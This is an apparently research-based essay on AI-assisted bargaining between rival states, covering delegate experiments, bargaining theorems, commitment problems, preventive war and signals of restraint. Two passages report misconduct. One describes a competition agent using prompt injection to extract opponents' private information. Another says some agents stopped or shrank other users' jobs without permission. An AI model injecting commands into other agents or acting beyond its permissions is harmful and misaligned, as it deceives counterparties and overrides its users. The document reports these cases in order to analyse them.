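Each side does better by buying the tool, whatever the other does. So both buy it, and each ends up 3 units worse off than if the tool had never existed.

Suppose the tool finds new trades instead. Each copy costs 3 units and adds 8 to the surplus, which the two sides always split equally.

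| Trade-finding tool | B doesn't buy | B buys |
|---|---|---|
| A doesn't buy | 15, 15 | 19, 16 |
| A buys | 16, 19 | 20, 20 |

Both sides buy tools again, but this time each gains 5 units. If they split the surplus equally, both benefit from equal access whenever the two tools together add more to the surplus than they cost.

However, half the value of a trade-finding tool goes to the other side, which weakens the reason to buy one. At a price of 5 units, A gets 14 if only it buys one and 15 if neither side does. B is in the same position, so neither buys, even though each would get 18 if both did. Rivals left to themselves may therefore spend too much on tools that claim a larger share of the value and too little on tools that create more of it.

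### Why some good deals stay out of reach

Even if both sides had perfect tools, they might still miss some good deals. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own value for an object, and the ranges of possible values overlap, no voluntary scheme can secure every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy.

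Suppose a seller owns a painting, and she and a buyer each value it at somewhere from 0 to 100, with every amount equally likely. Under a perfect scheme, she would sell whenever the buyer valued it more than she did.

Under such a scheme, a buyer with a value of 60 would get the painting 60% of the time, because the seller's value is below 60 in 60% of cases. A buyer with a value of 61 could pretend his value was 60. He would get the painting just as often and pay the same, but it would be worth one unit more to him each time. On average he would come out 0.6 units ahead of the buyer at 60, so the scheme must leave him at least that far ahead if he tells the truth.

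The same argument applies to every step up from 0. A buyer with value 0 can't end up with a loss, since he would refuse to take part. Adding up the steps, a buyer with value *v* must gain at least *v*²/200 on average, which is 18 units at a value of 60 and 16.7 units averaged over all buyers. The seller can lie in the other direction, by pretending the painting is worth more to her than it is, so she must also get 16.7 units on average.

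Together they need 33.3 units, but the trades create only 16.7 on average. An outsider would have to pay the other 16.7, and without that subsidy, no scheme can make every worthwhile trade happen.

Under the best available scheme, a sale happens only when the buyer's value is at least 25 above the seller's. In one simple game that achieves this, both write down a price, and they trade at the average of the two if the buyer's price is higher. A seller with a value of 40 does best to ask for about 52, and a buyer with a value of 60 does best to offer about 48, so they miss a trade that would have gained them 20 in total.

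This rule misses 44% of worthwhile trades, but they are the least valuable ones, so the pair loses only 16% of the possible gains. An outsider would have to pay at least 16.7 units per pair to make the missed trades happen, and those trades would add an average of 2.6 units of gains per pair.

Better bargaining can't get around the theorem. Whatever procedure two sides use, we can imagine a mediator who asks each side for its value and then makes the moves that side would have made for itself. If a side could gain by lying to this mediator, it could also gain by changing its strategy in the original talks. So any limit on what a mediator can achieve with honest reports also applies to every bargaining procedure, however skilled the AI delegates are and however many offers they exchange.

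### How much of the loss AI could remove

People often lose more of the possible gains from bargaining than the theorem makes unavoidable. *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining* (Larsen, 2020) studied about 265,000 negotiations at American wholesale used-car auctions, where a buyer and seller haggle if the top bid is below the seller's secret minimum. About 35% of the talks failed, and in over half of those failures the buyer valued the car more than the seller did. These missed deals accounted for 12% to 23% of the possible gains.

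Private information made only a small part of this loss unavoidable, about $9 to $59 a car. The actual bargaining fell short of the best achievable scheme by $223 to $1,123. Better negotiators or better rules might recover much of that difference, though the ideal scheme may require more knowledge than any real market has. Used cars also have well-known going rates. Governments may be much less sure what a rival would accept, so private information could cause them larger unavoidable losses.

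AI could also change the conditions the theorem depends on. If good forecasts showed that the painting was worth 20 to 40 to the seller and 50 to 70 to the buyer, a fixed price of 45 would always work. Overlapping ranges can also be harmless if only a few values are possible. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller's value is 1 or 4 and the buyer's is 0 or 3, so a price of 2 secures every good trade. But any small chance of values in between brings the problem back. The theorem also assumes that each side's value reveals nothing about the other's. The textbook chapter *Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem* cites work by economists Preston McAfee and Philip Reny showing that links between the two values matter.

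Bargaining over more issues at once can help too. Suppose the seller has 100 paintings whose values to her are independent. A mediator who knows that she should value about 25 of them above 75 can limit her to 25 such claims. If she exaggerates the value of one painting, she has to understate the value of another. *A note on linked bargaining* credits Jackson and Sonnenschein with proving in 2007 that the loss from private information shrinks towards zero as the number of linked bargains grows, and describes a refined method that makes the loss shrink much faster.

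Two sides can also trade efficiently through a single complicated deal if both know how large the total surplus could be, even if they don't know which package achieves it. *Negotiations with Multidimensional Uncertainty and the Efficiency of Integrated Deals* (Jackson, Sonnenschein and colleagues, 2025) shows this in theory and in laboratory experiments. For example, if both know that the best package is worth 30 in total, A could list every package that gives A exactly 15 and let B choose. Since every option gives A the same amount, B's favourite is the one with the largest total. An AI delegate could write a list far too long for a human negotiator.

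These results suit negotiations that already cover many issues, and *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa, 2026) includes international agreements among them. But a treaty may have only one or two issues that matter, and nobody knows how often a government's claims about them ought to be high. The agents that Cosentino and colleagues tested were also poor at trading one issue for another.

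Where verified disclosure works, it removes the problem, because a value that an auditor has confirmed is no longer private. An auditor can confirm how many missiles a country has or what a factory costs to run, but not how much a government fears a war, which no file records. A side that would settle for little may also refuse the audit.

The two sides could also commit to a bargaining procedure before they know how much a deal is worth to them. Myerson and Satterthwaite mention a scheme by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet that secures every good trade without a subsidy. Some people who already know their own value would expect to lose by taking part, but both sides can expect to gain on average if they commit before they know it. So two governments might agree in advance to a mediator's rules that they would reject once a dispute had begun. They would then have to follow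 those rules even when the rules went against them.

AI doesn't remove the limit if each side's values stay private, the ranges of possible values overlap, and either side can still walk away. An AI delegate has the same reason as a human ambassador to hide the least its government would accept.

### What happened when everyone had access

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) directly tested equal access to AI help by having 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each player privately knew what each colour was worth to them. On each turn, one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two could accept or decline.

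Everyone in a group could use or ignore the same help from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. As an advisor, the AI suggested a move that the player could change. As a coach, it commented on a move the player had drafted. As a delegate, it made the move itself, and the player could not veto it. Each group played one game with each kind of help. In an earlier experiment without AI, groups achieved 53.7% of the maximum possible gains.

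| Help available | Change in the group's gains (percentage points) | Players who would choose it again |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor | +0.6 | 44% |
| Coach | +2.6 | 15% |
| Delegate | +8.4 | 19% |

The remaining 21% wanted no AI. The most popular kind of help barely benefited the group, and fewer than one player in five chose the kind that seemed to help most, the delegate. The delegate's gain could be due to chance once we correct for the experiment having tested three kinds of help.

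Zhu, Thain and colleagues blame a "human filter". People tend to propose small, even swaps, while the AI proposed bolder trades that created more value. Players made about half of their offers without AI. When they asked the advisor, they changed 29% of its offers, more often shrinking the trade than enlarging it. After hearing from the coach, fewer than a third changed their offer.

The filter can't be the whole explanation, because accepted offers that came from the advisor created nearly as much value as those from the delegate. The offers that players made by hand differed more, creating 3.11 units per trade in the delegate games and 2.68 in the advisor games. Perhaps players learned from the delegates' offers, or perhaps the better bargainers chose to play by hand in those games. The AI also took about 10 seconds of each 60-second turn, leaving players less time to consider its advice.

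Players who never let the delegate make an offer got 21.8% of the maximum each, compared with 20.1% for those who did and 17.9% for players in the games without AI. These differences are also uncertain, but they fit the case of the trade-finding tool, where much of the benefit goes to the side that didn't buy it.

Ministers would probably prefer an advisor too, and they would have better reasons than the players did. A modest, even-handed offer can preserve a relationship that both countries will need later, while the players were strangers in a nine-turn game and had no such relationship to preserve.

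In Liang and Xu's supply-contract experiment, AI agents bargaining on both sides reached agreement in 98.9% of talks and captured 95.4% of the possible surplus. Better models on both sides raised that share, from 91.0% for the weakest group of models to 98.9% for the strongest. This is good evidence that equal access can create value, but the setting was easier than the one in the theorem because only the buyer had private information and a profitable deal always existed.

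The agents were also slow to agree, taking about three rounds when ideal play in the standard theory takes 1.25. The strongest models took the longest. Liang and Xu assigned a loss to each round of delay, and after they subtracted it, 66% of the surplus was left, compared with 96% under ideal play. A round between AI agents lasts seconds, so two governments might lose almost nothing from delay unless ministers had to read each offer.

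The advantage of appearing patient can also cancel out. A government can instruct its agent to bargain as if delay did no harm, even if it does. This wins a larger share if the other side believes it and doesn't do the same, but if both sides do it, neither gains and the talks take longer. Liang and Xu's agents needed 3.4 rounds when both sides were patient and 2.6 when the buyer was very impatient.

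Some tactics for claiming a larger share of the surplus shrink the surplus itself. In 2025 researchers at MIT ran a competition in which people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for AI agents, which then held over 180,000 negotiations about a chair, a rental contract and a job. Walsh reports in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that aggressive agents sometimes got better terms when they reached a deal, but they ended in deadlock more often. Warm agents generally did better if they also stood up for their own interests.

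One of the agents that was best at claiming value used prompt injection (text written to make another AI follow its commands) to get opponents to reveal private information. If everyone did this, everyone would need defences and nobody would gain. Jared Curhan, one of the organisers, adds that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side will keep negotiating anyway. A leader would therefore have less reason to be polite if it had made the follower worse off without a deal.

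### One agent for everyone, or one each?

Separate agents can also fail to work together even when nobody is trying to win. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared groups in which each user had their own agent with groups in which one agent served everyone. The single agent did better in all four settings. In one, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64% of the best possible result. Separate Opus 5 agents achieved 30% when they could message each other and 7% when they couldn't.

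Few of these failures looked like hard bargaining. As the groups grew from 4 users to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In another setting, where agents placed shared food orders and travel bookings, they nearly always sent a user's special request to the agent placing the order, but it arrived in time in only about half to two-thirds of cases. Some agents did behave aggressively. Those running on OpenAI's and Alibaba's models often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission, while those running on Opus 5 never did.

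Simple rules fixed much of this. In groups of four and eight, Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent told to put the most valuable jobs first, and the separate agents then beat the single agent. In a simulated clinic, better instructions raised the share of urgent patients who got a proper appointment from 71% to 95%, compared with 84% for the single agent. So people can keep their own agents without losing much if they accept common procedures.

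Rivals would find this harder. The users in these experiments told their agents the truth, so the single agent could take every request at face value. If two hostile governments shared one agent, each would have a reason to exaggerate its needs.

### An AI mediator that keeps secrets

A confidential mediator like the one Forethought describes would try to let each side keep its own delegate while one agent sees the whole problem. If the mediator announced only a deal or a failure and deleted everything else, governments could explore a deal without revealing much if they didn't reach one. *AI Mediators* (2026) proposes mediating earlier, when people design their agents, so that agents built to serve their own users also serve wider goals such as fairness and efficiency.

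Secrecy makes it safer to tell the mediator the truth, but a seller may still get a better price by overstating her minimum. A dishonest party could also use the mediator to find out the other side's limit. Suppose the follower's minimum is between 0 and 100, and the mediator will say whether an offer is high enough. The leader could ask about 50, then 25 or 75, and keep halving the range until, after seven answers, it was less than one unit wide. The mediator would therefore have to limit the number of attempts, but allowing only one would leave no chance to correct an honest mistake. The trick from the MIT competition is another danger, because a mediator holds both sides' secrets.

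Even an honest mediator has to choose among the deals that both sides would accept. A model slightly biased towards one kind of compromise would favour the same side in every negotiation, and both sides might miss it. If the delegates ran on the same model as the mediator, they could share its blind spots.

A leader might also not want a mediator. Suppose the leader gets 70% of a 30-unit surplus when direct talks succeed, but a quarter of them fail. On average, the leader gains 15.75 units and the follower gains 6.75. A mediator that always found a deal and split the surplus equally would give each side 15, so the leader would refuse. But both would accept a mediator that gave the leader 16.5 and the follower 13.5. The follower may therefore have to accept slightly less than half the surplus to get the leader to agree to neutral help.

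### Which gains survive equal access

In the 100-unit example, suppose again that half of negotiations fail without AI and the rest end in an equal split of the surplus. If both sides had equally good tools and every negotiation succeeded as a result, each side would gain an average of 7.5 units. If private information still prevented a deal in one negotiation out of ten, each would still gain 6.

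Equal access would remove the extra share that the leader could have taken with better tools, much as the stronger agents in Project Deal would lose their price advantage if everyone had one. In the extreme case where better tools would have let the leader take the whole surplus, it would get 55 with equal access instead of 70. The leader does better with shared tools than with none, but it may do better still by keeping them to itself.

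Equal tools also don't make the two sides equally strong. If the leader used a blockade to cut the follower's no-deal outcome to 10, two equally good AI delegates would quickly agree on 65 for the leader and 35 for the follower.

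## Why can a temporary lead make agreement impossible?

A temporary lead can make agreement impossible when the follower is strong enough to fight now, expects to be weak soon, and can't hold the leader to any promise about what happens then. Skilled negotiators and shared forecasts don't solve this, because it can happen even when both sides know everything. Political scientists call this a *commitment problem*, in which a deal fails because one party will later have the power and the incentive to break it.

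### Fear of a worse peace

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) describes a state that is growing stronger while its rival declines. The rising state would like to avoid an attack now by promising not to exploit its new strength later, and the declining state would like to accept. But once the balance has shifted, the stronger state can demand more, and the weaker one must either give way or fight at worse odds. Both states expect this, so the declining state can't believe the promise and may attack while it still has a good chance of winning. Such an attack is one kind of *preventive action*, meaning costly action now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later.

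In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, even if it does not expect an invasion. When Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990, it had no prospect of invading the United States, but the worry was that control of much of the world's oil could have let it drive a much harder bargain. This fear can arise even if neither side is greedy or misjudges the other's motives.

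Fearon's main example is Germany before the First World War. German leaders expected Russia's army to keep growing, and a stronger Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans, where it might have destabilised Germany's ally Austria-Hungary. Russian leaders might have wanted to promise moderation to avoid a German attack, but Fearon thinks such a promise would have been so plainly unenforceable that it wasn't worth proposing. Even if Germany could have monitored Russia perfectly, Austria-Hungary would have had to give way to a stronger Russia, and Russia would have been tempted to take advantage.

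He doesn't claim that this fear alone caused the war. At the start of the 1914 crisis, German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would back down. The fear of later weakness made them more willing to run the risk that it wouldn't.

### Ten periods

Suppose a leader and a follower divide 100 units in each of ten periods, and both value a unit in the last period as much as a unit today. If the follower fights now, whether by war, sabotage or blockade, it gets 40 units a period but loses 20 units once, for a total of 10 × 40 − 20 = 380. If it waits, the leader pulls ahead, and from the second period on the follower can enforce a share of only 10 units a period.

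The leader can give the follower at most the full 100 units today. It can promise 40 a period after that, but it will then have no reason to give more than 10. If the lead is permanent, waiting is therefore worth at most 100 + 9 × 10, or 190, to the follower. That is half of what the follower gets by fighting, so no deal holds.

Both sides end up worse off as a result. If the fight also takes 20 from the leader, the leader ends up with 580 and the follower with 380. With a reliable promise of 40 a period, they would have had 600 and 400.

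Now suppose the lead lasts only *k* periods, after which the follower recovers and can enforce 40 again. Waiting is then worth up to

100 + 10*k* + 40(9 − *k*) = 460 − 30*k*.

| Length of the lead | Waiting is worth at most | Least the leader must pay today | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 430 | 50 | Yes |
| 2 periods | 400 | 80 | Yes |
| 3 periods | 370 | 110 | No |
| 5 periods | 310 | 170 | No |
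| Permanent (9 periods) | 190 | 290 | No |

The follower loses 30 units for each extra period of the lead. The leader can't credibly promise to make up that loss later, so it has to compensate the follower in advance, and it has only 100 units. By the third period, it would need 110.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) gives a general rule for such cases. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts from one period to the next by more than the surplus from avoiding a fight. With a permanent lead, the leader could secure 580 by fighting now, but 810 from the second period on, when it can take 90 in each of nine periods. That shift of 230 is larger than the surplus from avoiding the fight, which is 40.

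Powell's rule also implies that the speed of the decline matters. Suppose the follower's strength falls evenly from 40 to 10 over nine periods, or about 3.3 units per period. After one period it could still fight for 36.7 units a period, which would be worth 310 after the cost of fighting. Including today's 100 units, waiting is worth up to 410, more than the 380 from fighting now. Waiting remains better in every later period too, so the two can stay at peace throughout a decline that would have led to a fight had it happened all at once. A leader whose AI improves gradually may therefore provoke less resistance than one whose AI improves suddenly, even if both end up equally far ahead.

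### When a short lead can become permanent

A lead of one or two periods allows a deal only if the lead then ends. But the leader could use those periods to sabotage the follower's research, buy up the chips the follower needs, or set up institutions that keep it behind. If the leader is sure to succeed, waiting is worth at most 190 to the follower, however short the lead would have been, so the deal fails.

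Even a small chance that the lead becomes permanent can make agreement impossible. Suppose the lead would normally last two periods, but the leader has a probability *q* of making it permanent. Waiting is then worth up to 400 − 210*q* to the follower, which is less than 380 if *q* is above 9.5%. If the lead would normally last one period, the threshold is about 21%.

The leader has good reason to try to make its lead permanent. In the second and last period of its lead, seven periods are still to come, and a permanent lead would give it 90 units in each of them instead of 60, a gain of 210. The follower could offer the leader the 10 units it would otherwise receive in the current period, but it can't credibly promise to accept less than 40 a period once it has recovered. So if making the lead permanent takes less than 200 units, the follower can't offer enough to stop the leader. The leader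 is now the party about to weaken, so it has the same reason to act early that the follower had at the beginning.

### Long treaties and short ones

Better negotiating tools alone probably wouldn't shift power enough to cause a fight. In the example, the follower would accept a permanent fall from 40 to just over 31 units a period if the leader paid it enough today. A negotiator one grade better was worth only 2 or 3 units by the earlier rough estimate. The danger comes from the military and economic power that a lead in general AI might bring at the same time.

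Even without a fight, a temporary lead affects which agreements each side wants. The leader wants to sign quickly because its position will never be better. The follower has reason to stall or to sign only short agreements. Suppose nine periods remain and the lead lasts for the first two. If the follower signs only short agreements, it gets 10 in each of the first two periods and 40 in each of the other seven, or 300 in total. It should therefore refuse any nine-period treaty that gives it less than 33.3 a period, though it might accept 10 a period in a treaty that ends with the lead.

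A follower that wrongly believes the lead is permanent would accept 10 a period for all nine periods, and lose 210 units. This gives the leader a reason to exaggerate how long its lead will last. But exaggerating before the lead begins is dangerous, because a follower that expects the lead to last three periods or more will fight. The follower needs a good forecast of AI progress to judge the leader's claim, and such forecasts are still weak.

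Even a treaty that looks binding may not help the leader for long, because the follower can demand new terms once it catches up. The leader will therefore prefer gains the follower can't easily take back, such as territory, a veto in an international body, or control of the chip supply.

Some of those gains would make the leader even stronger. Fearon gives the example of Finland, which in 1939 refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin apparently thought he needed to defend Leningrad. One of the Finns' main reasons was that they feared he would use the islands to press for more. Their refusal led to a war that both sides had wanted to avoid.

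Powell, discussing later work by Fearon, explains that small concessions need not lead to war if each one shifts the balance only slightly. The danger comes when a single concession, such as giving up a mountain pass, shifts it a lot. Similarly, a follower might be able to hand over its AI chips in small batches, even if handing them all over at once would leave it defenceless.

### When only one side can check

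A treaty may fail if only the leader has verification tools. Suppose both sides promise not to sabotage each other's AI projects. The leader can check that the follower is complying, but the follower has to take the leader's word. If the follower expects the lead to last two periods, it needs to be more than 90% sure that the leader isn't using the time to make its lead permanent, and one-way verification doesn't give it that assurance.

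Inspections can also weaken the follower by showing the leader where the follower keeps its data centres and how it defends them. Suppose the follower would recover to 37 units a period after an inspection, instead of 40. With a two-period lead, waiting would then be worth at most 379, slightly less than the value of fighting. Losing 3 units a period would be enough to prevent a deal, so the follower might refuse an inspection even if it had nothing to hide.

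Letting the follower inspect the leader as well would help only if the follower could still act on what it found. Fearon saw the same limit in a Russian promise. A follower that catches the leader cheating during the lead can enforce only 10 units a period, so it needs the warning earlier, while it can still fight for 40.

*Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, discusses work on this kind of early warning by the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro. They argue that large, rapid shifts in power usually come from deliberate decisions, such as starting a nuclear weapons programme. If a rival is sure to notice the programme in time, the threat of an attack can deter a state from starting it. The danger of war comes from uncertainty about whether a programme exists.

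An AI project may be harder to notice or measure than a missile programme. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI can't easily be counted the way planes and missiles can, and that tests of its abilities are often wrong. They think advanced AI might help monitor arms control agreements, but it remains doubtful whether states would accept the monitoring that an AI agreement would require.

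### Would states fight over AI?

Researchers disagree about whether fear of AI dominance would lead to preventive action. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance is met with sabotage by its rivals. The threat of sabotage is supposed to discourage such bids, much as the threat of retaliation discourages nuclear attacks.

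People who want the United States to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, often assume that it would bring a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that if states are rational and care most about survival, the same assumption implies that a race would raise the risk of war between great powers.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries grow fastest if they cooperate, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. This is weak evidence about what states would do, because the result depends on the assumption that sabotage benefits the country that does it.

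In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by contrast, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judge the absolute probability of war to be low. Clark (2025) reports in *Import AI 430* that, in a version of the paper from the research organisation RAND, they find an attack most likely if leaders expect AI to bring decisive advantages, rapid change and lasting gains for whoever gets there first. These conditions are close to those in the ten-period example, where the shift in power has to be large, sudden and long-lasting. Clark therefore thinks that teaching policymakers how powerful AI might become could make an attack more likely.

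Part of the disagreement may come from comparing actions that destroy very different amounts. In Powell's model of preventive war, fighting destroys a share *c* of everything at stake. Two very patient states will fight if the rising state's chance of winning is about to jump by more than *c*/(1 − *c*). A war that destroys 20% of the stakes is worth fighting to prevent a jump of more than 25 percentage points. If war would destroy half or more of the stakes, the jump would have to exceed 100 points, which is impossible.

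By this reasoning, no shift in power could justify an all-out nuclear war. But if sabotage worked as well as a war and destroyed only 5% of the stakes, it would be worth using to prevent a shift of just over 5 points. In practice, sabotage might only delay the rival, and the rival could retaliate. Still, it is consistent to expect a lot of sabotage and very little war.

The model may overstate how cautious governments are, though. A government can accept a small risk of nuclear war without choosing war. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States did so in the Cuban missile crisis. They think a state might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. A race could also make a war over Taiwan more likely, since the island produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

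They also give several reasons for doubt. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop a rival's AI programme, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. The first reason will weaken as governments take AI more seriously, but the other two may not.

The shift in power might also be smaller than people fear. According to Rendall and colleagues, Fearon himself argues in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligent opponent. If he is right, a country with a secure nuclear arsenal would keep much of its bargaining power however far it fell behind in AI, and would have less reason to strike early. Countries that are behind in AI and have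 no nuclear weapons would lack that protection.

The decision to attack, however, depends on what the follower believes. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, expects China to follow American AI projects closely and to get past much of their security. If so, China's beliefs about them should be fairly accurate. But influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence, which makes an early attack less likely.

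Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, list three things that a rival of the United States might doubt: that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, and that it would use it to threaten the rival's survival. Suppose the follower in the example gives each a 50% chance of being true and treats them as independent. It then has a one-in-eight expectation of ending up permanently at 10 units a period, and otherwise expects to keep enforcing 40. Waiting is worth up to about 426 to the follower, so a deal is possible, and remains possible until the follower puts the chance of a permanent lead at about 30%.

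Proof could therefore be dangerous as well as reassuring. If an auditor showed the follower that a permanent lead was coming, the follower would go from seeing a one-in-eight chance of it to being certain, and would fight. Patell and Guest add that a rival may expect any American lead to be temporary, in which case American restraint has to last only until the rival catches up.

The risk of war may be greatest after someone has gained the lead. Burdette and Demelash find that preventive war is relatively more likely to be fought to keep a monopoly on advanced AI than to stop a rival from getting one. The example suggests that this is partly because a leader in the last period of a two-period lead has 210 units to gain by making the lead permanent, and its rival is at its weakest.

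## Can a leader make a promise of restraint believable?

A leader can probably reassure a follower that is unsure how much danger it is in. It is much harder to reassure a follower that is certain the leader will soon dominate it, because a promise that binds the leader today may not bind it once it dominates.

Patell and Guest study this problem with the United States as the leader. They use "restraint" to mean choosing not to threaten other countries' survival, even with AI that would make that easy. A leader could keep a promise of such restraint and still take nearly all the surplus in every negotiation, so restraint might prevent a war without producing cooperative outcomes.

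Even a limited promise is controversial. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, oppose binding limits on AI, and critics may see any reassurance as a concession to an enemy. Patell and Guest reply that the United States would reassure its rivals in its own interest, to avoid a very damaging war. They point out that at times during the Cold War, the United States designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than winning a nuclear war.

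### Why a dominant leader might break its word

In the ten-period example, a reliable promise of 40 units a period for the follower would leave both sides 20 units better off than an attack at the start. But if the leader broke the promise as soon as it was ahead, it would gain 30 units in each of nine periods, or 270 in total, and the follower would lose the same amount.

Patell and Guest give two reasons why the follower might doubt the leader's promise. The first, the *power shift problem*, is that a penalty large enough to restrain the leader today may hardly matter once AI has made it much richer and stronger. For example, a fine worth a tenth of the leader's annual income would be worth only a hundredth if its economy grew tenfold. The second is that the leader's past good behaviour is weak evidence of how it will behave later, because other countries could still resist it at the time.

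The *type shift problem* is that the leader's aims may change. An election can replace a restrained government with an aggressive one, and officials may grow more ambitious as dominance comes within reach. Suppose the follower knows that the leader is restrained now, but thinks it has a probability *p* of being aggressive by the time it is dominant. Waiting then costs the follower 270*p* on average and attacking costs it 20, so it waits only if

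*p* ≤ 20/270,

or about 7.4%. A 1% chance each year that the leader turns aggressive would exceed that within eight years.

### Four costly signals

A leader can accept a cost to try to show that it means what it says. Patell and Guest sort these costs, following the political scientist Kai Quek, by when a government incurs them and whether its later behaviour affects their size.

| Signal | Who pays, and when | Example | Amount that would work here |
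|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only a leader that breaks its promise, afterwards | A public vow that voters would punish it for breaking | 270 or more |
| Sunk cost | Any leader, at once | Building a base to show that it will defend an ally | None |
| Installment cost | Any leader, later | Maintaining that base | None |
| Reducible cost | Any leader, at once, with a refund if it keeps its promise | A deposit with a third party | 270 or more |

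The last column follows from a simple model in Patell and Guest's appendices. The leader is either restrained or aggressive, and only the leader knows which. A restrained leader gains nothing from dominating the follower, while an aggressive one gains *D*, which is 270 in the example. In a preventive attack, each side loses *c*, which is 20. The leader first chooses a signal of size *m*, and the follower then decides whether to attack.

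A leader that has tied its hands incurs the penalty *m* only if it breaks its promise, so an aggressive leader keeps the promise only if *m* is at least *D*. If the penalty is 250, an aggressive leader promises restraint, avoids the attack, then breaks the promise and ends up 20 better off than if it had kept it. If the penalty is 270 or more, it gains nothing by breaking the promise. A penalty that large would also restrain a leader that became aggressive later, unless the new government valued dominance even more.

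The follower still learns nothing about the leader's character, because an aggressive leader would rather make the promise than be attacked. The exception is an aggressive leader that fears the follower will catch up and threaten it if it leaves its advantage unused. If that prospect is at least as bad for the leader as an attack now, and the penalty is at least *D* + *c*, or 290, the leader would rather be attacked than make the promise, and its refusal reveals that it is aggressive.

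A penalty of 270 has no obvious source. American voters may not want to punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States benefited. Other governments usually punish a cheat by refusing to deal with it later, but a dominant state may no longer need them. Patell and Guest think some penalty would remain, since a country might rather be admired for its prosperity than rule as a tyrant, but they doubt it would be enough.

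Sunk costs can't make a promise of restraint believable, because an aggressive leader would give up more than a restrained one to look harmless. A restrained leader saves 20 by preventing an attack, so it will give up at most 20. An aggressive leader saves the same 20 and then gains 270, so it will give up as much as 290. Any sacrifice large enough to deter the aggressive leader would deter the restrained leader first. In an ordinary crisis, a state can show that it cares about the dispute by mobilising its troops, because a state that cared less would not bother, but here the state with the worst intentions has the most to gain from looking harmless.

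Installment costs fail for the same reason. If the leader had to spend 2 units in each of the nine later periods, the total of 18 would be low enough for a restrained leader to accept, but an aggressive leader would also accept it and still end up 252 ahead.

A reducible cost works under the same condition as tied hands: the deposit must be at least *D*. Its advantage is that a leader that breaks its promise loses the deposit whether or not voters or foreign governments want to punish it. But the deposit is hard to raise. The leader and the follower have only 100 units between them in the first period, so the leader can't put down 270 before its lead begins. It would have to pledge wealth that it expects to gain from AI.

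### Binding oneself through institutions

*After Victory* (Ikenberry, 2000) argues that leading states have limited their own power before. A state that wins a major war suddenly has far more power than the countries around it. It can dominate them, withdraw, or build institutions that constrain everyone, including itself. Ikenberry argues that such institutions "limit the returns to power", so weaker states know that a loss in one dispute will be limited and temporary. In return, they accept lasting arrangements that suit the leader.

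Ikenberry's main example is the United States after the Second World War. Between 1944 and 1951 it led the creation of the United Nations, NATO, the Bretton Woods economic institutions and several alliances in Asia. Relations among the industrial democracies stayed stable even after the Soviet threat was gone. Britain had less success in 1815, partly because the other powers were not democracies and could not make binding commitments. He thinks Woodrow Wilson could have reached an institutional bargain in 1919 but handled it badly.

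Ikenberry expects a large gap in power to make these bargains easier. A very strong leader can do without short-term gains, and weaker states have more reason to want limits on it. This is encouraging for a country with a big lead in AI. But he expects institutions to bind democracies better, because outsiders can see how a democracy makes decisions and try to influence them. That would make it easier for the United States than for China to reassure others.

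Schweller, in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, a review of the book, doubts that institutions bind a dominant state in this way. Glaser (2019) develops the objection in *A Flawed Framework*, arguing that a powerful state can't effectively limit its own use of force when the stakes are high, which is when weaker states most need it to. This is close to the condition for tied hands. A state loses something by leaving an institution, but perhaps much less than it could gain by using its power.

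West Germany is Glaser's best evidence. After the war, Britain and France could have tried to contain West Germany within a purely European institution. They wanted American power in Europe instead, because they didn't trust such an institution to restrain West Germany once it had recovered and rearmed. They worried less about the United States, but Glaser attributes this to their belief that American intentions were benign, not to the institutions.

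Glaser also stresses that these institutions tied the United States to its allies, while the Soviet Union remained outside. A follower that might launch a preventive attack is more like the Soviet Union than like France. Ikenberry, however, thinks Soviet leaders accepted a united Germany in NATO partly because Western institutions made the West less likely to exploit their weakness. But the Soviet Union also had a large nuclear arsenal to protect it, and a follower facing a truly dominant leader could not rely on such protection.

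A later government can also leave the institutions that an earlier one joined. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026), Trump ordered American departments to stop participating in and funding 66 international organisations, 31 of them part of the United Nations. A follower would reasonably take this as evidence that American commitments can change with the president, although leaving such bodies is very different from attacking a rival.

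### Removing the option

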